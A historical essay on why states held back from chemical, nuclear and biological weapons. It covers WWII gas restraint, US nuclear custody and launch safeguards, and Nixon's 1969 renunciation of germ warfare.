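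### Legro's comparison of three limits

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not stop countries from breaking other limits in the same war. His book *Cooperation under Fire* examines three forms of warfare that many people between the wars considered barbaric: submarine attacks on civilian ships, the bombing of civilian targets and poison gas. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), an article drawn from the same research, compares how Britain and Germany handled each of them.

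The comparison is useful because both governments wanted limits on submarine warfare, bombing and gas at the outbreak of war, although they considered all three militarily important. Submarine warfare escalated soon after the fighting began, and the limits on bombing collapsed somewhat later, but the limit on gas held.

Legro concentrates on accidents, since they test whether a limit can survive a provocation. He sets out four theories of when an accident will lead to escalation:

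| Theory | When escalation is likely |
|---|---|
| Friction, from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz | When operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor |
| Security dilemma | When striking first brings an advantage, so each side fears that the other will |
| Traditional organization theory | In most wars, because all armed forces want freedom of action and victory |
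| Organizational culture, Legro's own theory | When the weapon suits the way a service already prefers to fight |

Legro uses "culture" to mean an armed service's beliefs about the best way to win wars. If a weapon fits those beliefs, commanders treat an enemy's mistake as a provocation and stress the benefits of escalating. If it doesn't, they accept that the mistake was an accident, play it down and reassure the other side.

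Accidents of each kind happened during the war. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship. The German navy saw attacks on trade as the main purpose of its submarines, and it soon dropped the remaining restrictions on such attacks. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain's air force had long believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, and it raided Berlin the next night.

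On 8 September 1939, retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jaslo and, according to Schmaltz, used mustard gas mines by mistake instead of ordinary explosives. The gas injured 14 German soldiers, two of them fatally. Germany could have used the incident as an excuse for gas warfare but did not. The army investigated, and military doctors and the SS began testing treatments for mustard gas wounds. The SS ran its tests on 31 prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

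The security dilemma explains Germany's restraint poorly. A secret weapon against which the enemy has no defence gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, so the theory predicts that Germany would use tabun. Traditional organization theory explains it no better, since by Speer's account the soldiers opposed gas and the politicians wanted it. Legro's theory fits both Germany's restraint and the split between soldiers and politicians.

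The evidence that the German army disliked gas is mixed. The army ran three chemical warfare research centres with more than 1,000 employees in total, and the General Staff wanted over twice as much of most gases as the factories made. Legro himself writes that the army had no qualms about adding gas to its arsenal. It seems to have wanted gas in reserve but not to use it first, which is also how an army that feared retaliation would behave. Speer attributed the officers' opposition to Allied air power, not to any belief about the proper way to fight. So in Germany's case, it is hard to separate the effect of culture from that of deterrence.

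Retaliation with gas may also have been more frightening than retaliation with submarines or bombs. Germany depended less than Britain on overseas trade, so it had less to fear from submarines. With bombing, each side could hope to do more damage than it suffered. A gas war would have hurt both, and the side without control of the air would have suffered more. Britain's restraint was conditional. In 1940, when it expected a German landing, it planned to use gas on the invasion beaches, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*.

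### The chemical weapons taboo

Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, also political scientists, argue in a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996) that deterrence doesn't explain why governments came to treat gas as a special kind of weapon. They attribute this to a taboo, a shared belief that decent states do not use such weapons. The taboo grew out of international agreements, beginning with a ban on gas shells at the Hague in 1899, before any army had used them on a large scale. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. On this view, the taboo also helps explain why armies were so badly prepared, since planners had less reason to build their strategies around a forbidden weapon.

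Legro mentions an oddity that supports the idea. American forces in the Pacific burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered it illegitimate to gas them. It is hard to see how the amount of suffering could explain that distinction.

A taboo alone can't explain this restraint. Submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians also carried a stigma in 1939, but countries did both during the war. Nor was the German regime held back by any moral objection to killing people with gas. It murdered Jews, Sinti, Roma and disabled people with hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide, and its doctors tested war gases on prisoners. Schmaltz notes that the two gases used for mass murder disperse too quickly to be useful in the open, so the killings don't show that Germany was willing to use gas in battle. If the taboo influenced Germany's leaders,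 it was because they feared how others might respond if they broke it.

Other countries' behaviour also supports the deterrence explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had accepted the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas in China but not against the Western powers, as Trench Art observes. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The Japanese case is especially hard for Legro's theory to explain, because the same army, with the same culture, used gas against one enemy and not another. Price and Tannenwald can account for these cases by arguing that the taboo applied mainly between states that regarded each other as civilized, but deterrence is a simpler explanation.

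Fear of retaliation is therefore the best-supported single explanation for German restraint from 1943 onwards, and the army's lack of enthusiasm made that fear more effective. The mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve gas may have contributed, but the evidence for it is a defendant's account of one conversation.

After Germany's defeat revealed its nerve agents, other countries produced them. The United States made more than 16,000 tons of sarin in the 1950s, more than all the nerve gas Germany had produced, and kept its chemical weapons when it renounced germ warfare in 1969. The Soviet Union made more than 7,000 tons of sarin and 9,000 tons of soman, a third German nerve agent, in the 1960s. By the 1980s Iraq was producing tabun and sarin for its war with Iran, and it used them.

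## How did custody rules keep nuclear weapons from unauthorised use?

After 1945 the United States tried to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, meaning use that the president has neither ordered nor approved in advance. Fear of retaliation can restrain a government, but it does little to stop one officer from firing a weapon without orders. The United States first gave the bombs to a civilian agency, so that the armed forces could not use them without asking. After the armed forces took over the bombs, it relied more on codes, locks and rules about who could be near a weapon.

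### Civilian custody, 1946–67

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians to take over from the wartime bomb project, and gave it custody of every American bomb. Only the president could transfer weapons to the armed forces. Congress had rejected a proposal to let serving officers help run the agency. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), people expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians, and thought such a weapon belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

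At first, the United States had little to guard. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team able to assemble them.

The armed forces soon asked for custody. General Kenneth Nichols argued that the chain of command should run unbroken from the president to the units that would fight, and that people who might use a bomb in battle needed practice handling it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Much of this dispute was about whether the weapons would work rather than whether a general might start a war. In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand over the stockpile. Truman refused and said publicly that custody was a "proper function of the civil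 authorities."

Civilian custody was already weak in practice. By 1950 one storage site, Baker, had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs. The Commission employees could not have stopped the military by force, so civilian control depended on officers obeying the law.

The design of the early bombs provided a stronger barrier, because their nuclear material came in a separate capsule. When the Korean War began in 1950, President Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Atomic Energy Commission kept the capsules in the United States. Without the capsules, commanders overseas could not have set off a nuclear explosion. Truman weakened this protection in 1951 by sending a small number of capsules to Guam, and President Eisenhower approved many more in 1953.

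From 1955 Eisenhower let the Commission keep custody of the most powerful weapons even at military bases and on ships. These weapons had yields above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Civilian custodians went to live alongside the weapons, which proved impractical at sea. The defense secretary also complained that a civilian's presence on board, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what a ship was carrying. In 1956 the Commission began to appoint the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its custodians, even though the custodians were supposed to act as a check on those officers.

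Eisenhower ended this fiction in 1959 by transferring all the weapons at military bases and on ships to the Defense Department, which then held about 82 per cent of the stockpile. By 1966 the Commission held only about 6 per cent and saw no practical purpose in keeping it. Giving it up would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year, and President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

Speed was the main reason for the change. According to the US Department of Defense history, the time for operational decisions had fallen from hours to minutes. Missiles stood ready with their warheads attached, and newer designs sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so nobody could keep it in a separate building. Split custody survived in places. In 1969 state National Guard units operated many of the country's Nike Hercules air defence missiles, but a separate detachment at each site controlled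 the plug that armed the warhead.

### Four safeguards and the failures they prevent

The most basic safeguard is the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A policy that Truman approved in September 1952 said that the president would authorise the defense secretary to use atomic weapons, under whatever conditions the president chose. The rule forbids commanders from making that decision alone, but it cannot physically stop them, so the other safeguards exist largely to make the rule harder to break.

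The two-person rule guards against an individual acting alone. It requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. Minuteman missile crews work in pairs for this reason. They first enable a missile, which an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol, and then give a "launch vote" to fire it. The rule offers less protection against two people acting together.

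A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. Without them, neither a thief nor even a unanimous crew can use the weapon. A weapons designer quoted in Bellovin (2004) said that bypassing one of these locks should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end." Bellovin lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the locks are meant to stop, and says that concern about allies was the original motive.

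The worry about allies came from American weapons in Europe, where by 1960 some allied aircraft stood on 15-minute alert with American nuclear bombs attached. The Defense Department argued that it still had custody because an American guarded each weapon and getting past him would take force. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year, doubted that the arrangement was legal, and recommended locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The National Security Archive says that President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons for the allies until there were plans for locks.

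Kennedy ordered them in June 1962. The memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, sets out four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single "psychotic" individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle.
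4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt with part of the first problem. No available lock could fully solve the fourth, since a captor would have time to work on the weapon, so he wanted research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered American as well as allied forces under NATO and would cost about $23 million.

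The military tries to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons by checking each person's health, behaviour and record before they start work, and it can withdraw their certification later. In 2008, for example, the Air Force decertified three missile officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota who had fallen asleep while in possession of launch code devices, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This screening can catch a known weakness, but it is much less useful against someone who has shown no sign of one.

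### The always/never problem

In *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1992) called the conflict between keeping nuclear weapons usable and preventing their misuse the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks summarizes it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Making them unusable would prevent misuse, but deterrence depends on the first requirement, because an enemy who thinks it can prevent retaliation has less to fear from attacking.

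Most safeguards against unauthorised use give a valid order one more way to fail:

| Safeguard | How it could block a valid order |
|---|---|
| Civilian custody | The custodian hands over the weapon too late |
| Separate nuclear capsules | The capsules do not reach the base in time |
| Presidential authority | The president is dead or out of contact |
| Two-person rule | One of the two is injured or refuses |
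| Coded lock | The code does not arrive, or the lock jams |
| Personnel screening | Too few people qualify to keep every post filled |

A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in getting nuclear weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. The next year Eisenhower approved a procedure that would transfer them automatically in an emergency.

Coded locks pose a more severe version of the same problem. If a missile needs a code from outside the launch centre, two crew members who decide to start a war cannot fire it. But if a surprise attack destroys Washington and everyone who has the code is dead or cut off, a surviving crew with a working missile cannot retaliate either. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy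 its means of sending launch orders.

One solution is to let more people release the code. This makes retaliation after an attack more likely, but it also raises the risk of misuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attack has an even chance of killing or cutting off each person who can release the code, independently of the others. If only the president can release it, the attack prevents retaliation half the time. If seven commanders can too, the attack has to kill or cut off all eight people, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. But if each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the power while in the job, the chance that at least one of the seven does so rises from zero to 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7 per cent.

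The country would run that 0.7 per cent risk in peacetime but would gain from the arrangement only if the attack came. The gain would probably be smaller than calculated, because one large attack could hit several commanders at once.

Blair writes that in the Soviet Union, by contrast, delegating launch authority was anathema to the centralized political culture, so the country dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system that automated retaliation. It also followed the United States in planning to launch on warning, before enemy missiles landed. This would let leaders order retaliation before an attack could kill them, but a false alarm could start the war.

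*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's conclusion that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". That is true if "always" and "never" are taken literally. In practice, governments had to decide which failure they feared more, and in the 1950s the United States mostly worried that its weapons would not be used in time.

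### Eisenhower's advance delegation

In the mid-1950s Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) notes that war plans called for thousands of such weapons. Eisenhower approved guidelines for a wider delegation in May 1957 and detailed instructions based on them in late 1959.

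*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes instructions that let some American commanders order nuclear retaliation if they had no time or no way to reach higher authority. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could retaliate only against a major attack, nuclear or conventional, on the United States or on large American forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, for example, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

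Eisenhower knew delegating this authority was risky and repeatedly tightened the wording. He said delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. Bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that this might happen before they reached their targets.

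A commander who followed these instructions would have had the president's authority, so he would not have formally broken the rules. But he would have had to decide whether an attack was "major" and whether the president was really unreachable, in conditions that would have made both very hard to judge. The public did not know that anyone but the president might decide to use nuclear weapons. The first published reference to the instructions appeared in the early 1980s, and the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first documentary proof. That evidence shows that the arrangement continued into the early 1960s, so for a time Washington was ordering locks for weapons in Europe while top commanders had advance permission to use them.

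### Resistance to locks and the row over eight zeros

Many officers disliked the locks because a lock might keep them from carrying out a valid order. Before Kennedy's decision, some people also worried that hastily made equipment would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the devices were simple. He added that Washington could, if necessary, release the combination to the American custodian in the field. Releasing it early would have made the weapons as ready to use as before, but would have removed most of the protection the locks provided.

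Kennedy's order applied only to weapons under NATO commands. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was ready. Minuteman did get a panel for entering an enabling code, but whether the panel worked as a lock before 1977 is disputed.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a Princeton researcher, said that the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. After press reports repeated the claim, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply, which said that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

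Blair (2015) responded by citing a 1973 operating manual, according to which the code switches were set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The manual alone shows only how the switches were set when no launch was under way. But Blair also reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, and that thousands of former crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place.

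Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 is stronger evidence on the main point, that crews had the enabling code with them, whatever its digits were. It says the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the centre. Until then, crew members would still have had to conspire to defeat the two-person rule, but the panel would not have stopped them. According to Blair, the Air Force told Congress that crews had needed to receive a code before launch in the 1970s as well as in later decades, and did not mention that the equipment and procedure had changed in 1977.

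Strategic Air Command made the change in 1977 to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant longer hours for the rest, so it decided to let one crew member sleep while the other kept watch. Because this relaxed the two-person rule, it needed a real lock to compensate. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* explains that the codes now come from outside the crew, from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

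### A president who orders an attack

None of these safeguards stops a president who decides to use nuclear weapons. They help crews confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out, whether or not the order is wise. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The two-person rule applies to missile crews but not to the president, who also does not go through the screening that crews do.

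Civilian custody likewise did not restrain the president. When Truman refused to give the generals custody of the bombs in 1948, he kept the decision to use them for himself, and he was the only leader who had ever used them. Custody rules made it less likely that someone else would use the bombs without the president's approval, but they cannot explain why later presidents held back.

According to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, no Cabinet member could limit a president's authority to order a nuclear strike as of January 2018. Blair was then campaigning for stronger checks on an American first strike. In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held the first congressional hearing on the subject in more than four decades.

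## Why did the United States close its germ weapons programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own?

An American president can give up a weapon largely on his own authority. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced germ warfare, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it was the largest in the world. Both countries had nuclear weapons, so neither needed germs to deter an attack. They differed more in who took part in the decision and in how much outsiders could find out about the programme.

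### The American arsenal

The American programme began in 1942 at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick), an army airfield in Maryland. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, describes what it produced in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of a popular history by Ed Regis. By the late 1960s the army had two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to disable people rather than kill, and two toxins (poisons that living things produce). It kept filled munitions in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In trials over the Pacific in 1964, aircraft released bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. Tucker thinks the results showed that a germ attack on a whole city was feasible.

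The stocks were small. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon they were "in terms of pounds, not tons", according to minutes in Air University's collection of declassified documents. He was presumably leaving out agents meant to destroy crops, since the government had been replacing wheat rust, a fungus, at 16 tons a year. The production plant at Pine Bluff mattered more, since Wheeler said it could start production in 30 days but would take two to three years to reopen if the government closed it.

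### Dead sheep and Laird's request

The controversy that led to the closure began in March 1968, when the army tested nerve gas, a chemical weapon, in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and sheep began dying on nearby grazing land. Regis's history puts the number killed at 3,000. In a 2009 case study for the National Defense University, Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan report more than 6,000 killed or injured.

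The army ran both the chemical and the biological weapons programmes, and officials habitually called them by one name, "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. The United States was widely criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. More than 5,000 scientists, encouraged by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, signed a petition against germ weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Congress was losing patience too, and a law approved on 19 November 1969 restricted how the armed forces could transport and test such weapons, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

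Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, acted before most of this pressure arrived. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the two programmes' structure, the policy behind them and "our public posture". He asked the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials settle defence and foreign policy, to take up the matter at once. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) notes that Laird expected criticism to grow.

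Kissinger agreed, and in late May the president ordered a study. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) asked for an account of the threat, the possible uses of chemical and biological agents, the aims of research, the costs, the legal position and the options for arms control. This was the first such review in more than 15 years. Nixon later recalled that the country's capabilities in this field were a taboo subject when he sat on the council as Eisenhower's vice-president.

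### Who wrote the review

The army owned the germ weapons programme and would normally have supplied most of the facts and probably most of the argument, but it did not do so for this study. Kissinger gave the study to an interdepartmental group that included the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency. Tucker and Mahan report that the Army Staff had little part in it, and that Laird considered a Defense Department paper for the study parochial and had the paper replaced.

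The surviving correspondence fits their account. Laird told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary handling the Pentagon's contribution, to include the views of the interested parts of the department and to consult him while papers on the main questions were being drafted. In a handwritten note, quoted in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird reminded Nutter that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". The Pentagon's contribution came late, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October.

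Meanwhile, the government stopped replacing the stocks. Germ agents decay in storage, so the arsenal would shrink for as long as the review went on. The delay therefore worked against the people who wanted to keep the weapons, although delay ordinarily helps such people.

Scientists made the case against germ weapons early. Over the summer, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had concluded that the United States should renounce offensive germ warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

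### Were germ weapons really of little use?

By October, staff at the National Security Council had written that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They gave three reasons:

1. The effects were hard to predict and hard to confine to a target.
2. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add nothing.
3. Retaliation would be slow, because the victim would have to notice the attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the enemy to fall ill.

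DuBridge later told Nixon that a country might not discover it was under attack until the disease had incubated for about two weeks, and that it might then need about two more weeks to retaliate.

There was a slightly better case for weapons meant to disable rather than kill. The Joint Chiefs imagined using one before landing on an island, so that the defenders would have a high fever when the troops arrived. When Kissinger asked whether such an agent might kill people who were already weak, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, conceded that it would probably kill some children, old people and sick people. At a later meeting Kissinger said that the available incapacitants were "lethal to anyone without two nurses."

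Tucker disputes the first of the three reasons. He argues that the field trials had shown the agents to behave fairly predictably, and that Nixon's public warning about global epidemics was misleading because none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person. Vincent McRae of the White House science office, however, told the review group that there was little data for judging effectiveness even in the island case. If Tucker is right about the trials, the government understated what it was giving up. But his objection does not affect the other two reasons, and the second is the most important, because a country that could already destroy Soviet cities within an hour had little to gain from making their inhabitants ill two weeks later.

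Countries without nuclear weapons had more to gain from germ weapons. At the review group's meeting on 30 October, everyone agreed that a state could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and Vannoy said germ weapons would be highly effective against civilians. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and wanted other governments to believe that germ weapons were not worth developing. On this reading, Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to reduce an attention hazard, since an American programme drew other countries' attention to the weapon's potential. The minutes show that officials saw the danger, but not that it determined Nixon's decision.

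### The Joint Chiefs stand alone

Kissinger opened the meeting of 30 October by setting out three choices. The government could keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating weapons, or keep only research. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) shows that much of the discussion then went into what "only research" would mean. By 17 November, when Kissinger briefed Nixon, he had split this choice into two:

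| Option | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| Keep lethal and incapacitating weapons | The Joint Chiefs |
| Keep incapacitating weapons only | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep research for both offence and defence | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep research for defence only | Every other agency |

The split between offensive and defensive research raised a problem that persists. Vannoy said that purely defensive research was pointless because the armed forces needed offensive weapons to test their defences. Nutter thought the line between the two was hard to draw. McRae suggested drawing it at engineering, so that a defensive programme could study an agent but not develop the means to produce it quickly. Edward Proctor of the CIA similarly suggested that a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. Kissinger concluded that a working defensive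 programme would need to include some offensive work.

Kissinger also questioned Vannoy's case for keeping the weapons, asking why the United States would want germs if it was already using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked how anyone could be sure an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy's better argument was that a future treaty might strictly limit nuclear weapons and leave the United States facing a Soviet germ capability it could not match.

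The United States closed its programme without knowing whether the Soviet Union had one. Proctor said that the CIA had no information about Soviet plans and that the intelligence it did have was "at best ambiguous". Kissinger mentioned a Czech chemist who had told him of a major effort but had not made clear whether it involved chemicals or germs. Most of the officials involved did not think that knowing would change the decision, because the United States would respond to a Soviet germ attack with conventional or nuclear weapons.

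Nixon heard the arguments on 18 November and called the issue "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge." Wheeler first argued for the Joint Chiefs that the stocks should be kept because they were cheap, the United States would need to be able to respond, and nobody could verify what an enemy had. He later said that the chiefs felt less strongly about germs than about chemical weapons and wanted a small defensive research programme, which was close to what everyone else wanted.

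Laird, and to some extent the generals, saw the concession on germ weapons as a way to protect chemical weapons. He argued that the government should stop treating the two together, because people who opposed germ weapons went on to oppose chemical ones, which he thought the country needed for deterrence. The day before, he had told Kissinger that people could support biological research, but that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone."

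It is hard to say how much the procedure changed the result. Public opinion, Congress, the scientists and the State Department were all against the programme, so Nixon might have reached the same decision from a paper written by the army. But such a paper could have played down the option of closing the programme, or described the weapons' usefulness in terms no outsider could challenge. Because other agencies helped to write the review, the Joint Chiefs had to defend the weapons to people who had no stake in them, and they did not do it very well.

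### What Nixon announced

On 25 November 1969, Nixon told reporters at the White House that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He said the United States would renounce every form of it, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. It would also support the principles of a British draft treaty banning germ weapons.

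Nixon kept the chemical weapons stockpile, but he promised not to use the weapons first and asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the order that put his decisions into effect, ended official use of the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare), as Laird had wanted.

Nixon renounced germ weapons unconditionally, without waiting for the Soviet Union to make a similar promise. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, said that American intelligence would keep watching for "an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints."

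The decision brought an immediate political reward. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, according to which Nixon had Kissinger tell the staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. The United States gave up little financially, since Wheeler put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. The case is a weak example of resisting temptation by the AI Impacts standard, which requires that the thing given up have substantial value, because most of the US government did not want the weapons.

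### Toxins, stocks and laboratories

Within weeks, officials realized it was unclear whether Nixon had renounced toxins, because they come from living organisms but are chemicals and do not multiply in the body. The army had 23,000 cartridges containing botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes severe food poisoning, and small amounts of shellfish poison and snake venom. In December, Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff described the toxin programme as small and said it produced toxins only for research, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

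Guhin recommended classing toxins as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the classification because he thought biological agents were distinguished by their ability to reproduce. The classification was scientifically reasonable, but it would have let the army keep making toxins in bacterial cultures, in the same kind of plant it had just promised to close. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing toxins by any method. The Defense Department's civilian leaders wanted research into making them by purely chemical means, which nobody in the United States could yet do. Nixon ended the dispute in February 1970 by renouncing toxin weapons however they were made.

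In July, Laird sent Nixon a plan for destroying the stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported that the agencies agreed on every phase of the destruction. DuBridge had urged the government to publicize it so that the world would continue to believe in the new policy. Laird also proposed halving the research budget, from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and transferring the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff to the health department. Nixon had told the council in November that moving work to the health department "relaxes the scientists." Much of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre.

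The army kept a defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, and the boundary between offensive and defensive research, which Vannoy and McRae had argued about, remained vague. Nixon's order allowed research into whatever offensive aspects of an agent were "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required." In July 1970 Guhin was still trying to find out whether any of this research had to be secret. The first annual review found that only the workings of attack-warning devices might need to be classified, because an enemy who understood them could evade them.

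Later defensive work was more ambitious. In September 2001 the New York Times described secret American projects, including a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier strain of anthrax. Some officials feared that they might violate the treaty. Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the powder came from.

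### The toxin the CIA kept

In September 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept toxins in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The agency had worked with Fort Detrick between 1952 and 1970 on poisons for covert operations, including plots to kill Fidel Castro. When Fort Detrick was preparing to destroy its stocks, CIA staff moved about 11 grams of shellfish toxin to one of the agency's buildings, where it stayed for five years. Wampler, citing an inventory printed with the hearings, also lists 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox among the agency's holdings.

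Nathan Gordon, who had run the CIA's chemistry branch, told the senators that he had understood the order to apply to the Defense Department. The wording gives him a little support, since Nixon told the defense secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks but asked the CIA's director only to monitor what other countries did. However, the director received a copy of the order and had attended the meeting where Nixon considered the matter. He could hardly have thought that a renunciation by the United States excluded one of its agencies.

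Eleven grams of toxin was a small amount, and nothing suggests that the president knew of it. Still, a few employees evaded a presidential order for five years by putting some containers in a storeroom. No inspector checked compliance with the order, and the agency best placed to keep a secret had to report on itself. A congressional investigation with the power to demand documents and testimony discovered the toxin. Soviet citizens had no comparable body to investigate their government.

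### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any they have. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

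The convention has no verification system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. American officials understood this weakness from the start. Vannoy told the review group that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce germ weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that it would be even harder to tell whether a plant's work was offensive or defensive. He asked whether the United States would mind intrusive inspections of its own plants, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department said there would be "complications".

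They went ahead because of an argument that two other State Department officials made at the same meeting. William Cargo said that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. Richard Pedersen concluded that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever benefit it brought. On this view, the United States would gain if the Soviet Union complied, and Soviet cheating would leave the United States no worse off than if it had renounced the weapons alone.

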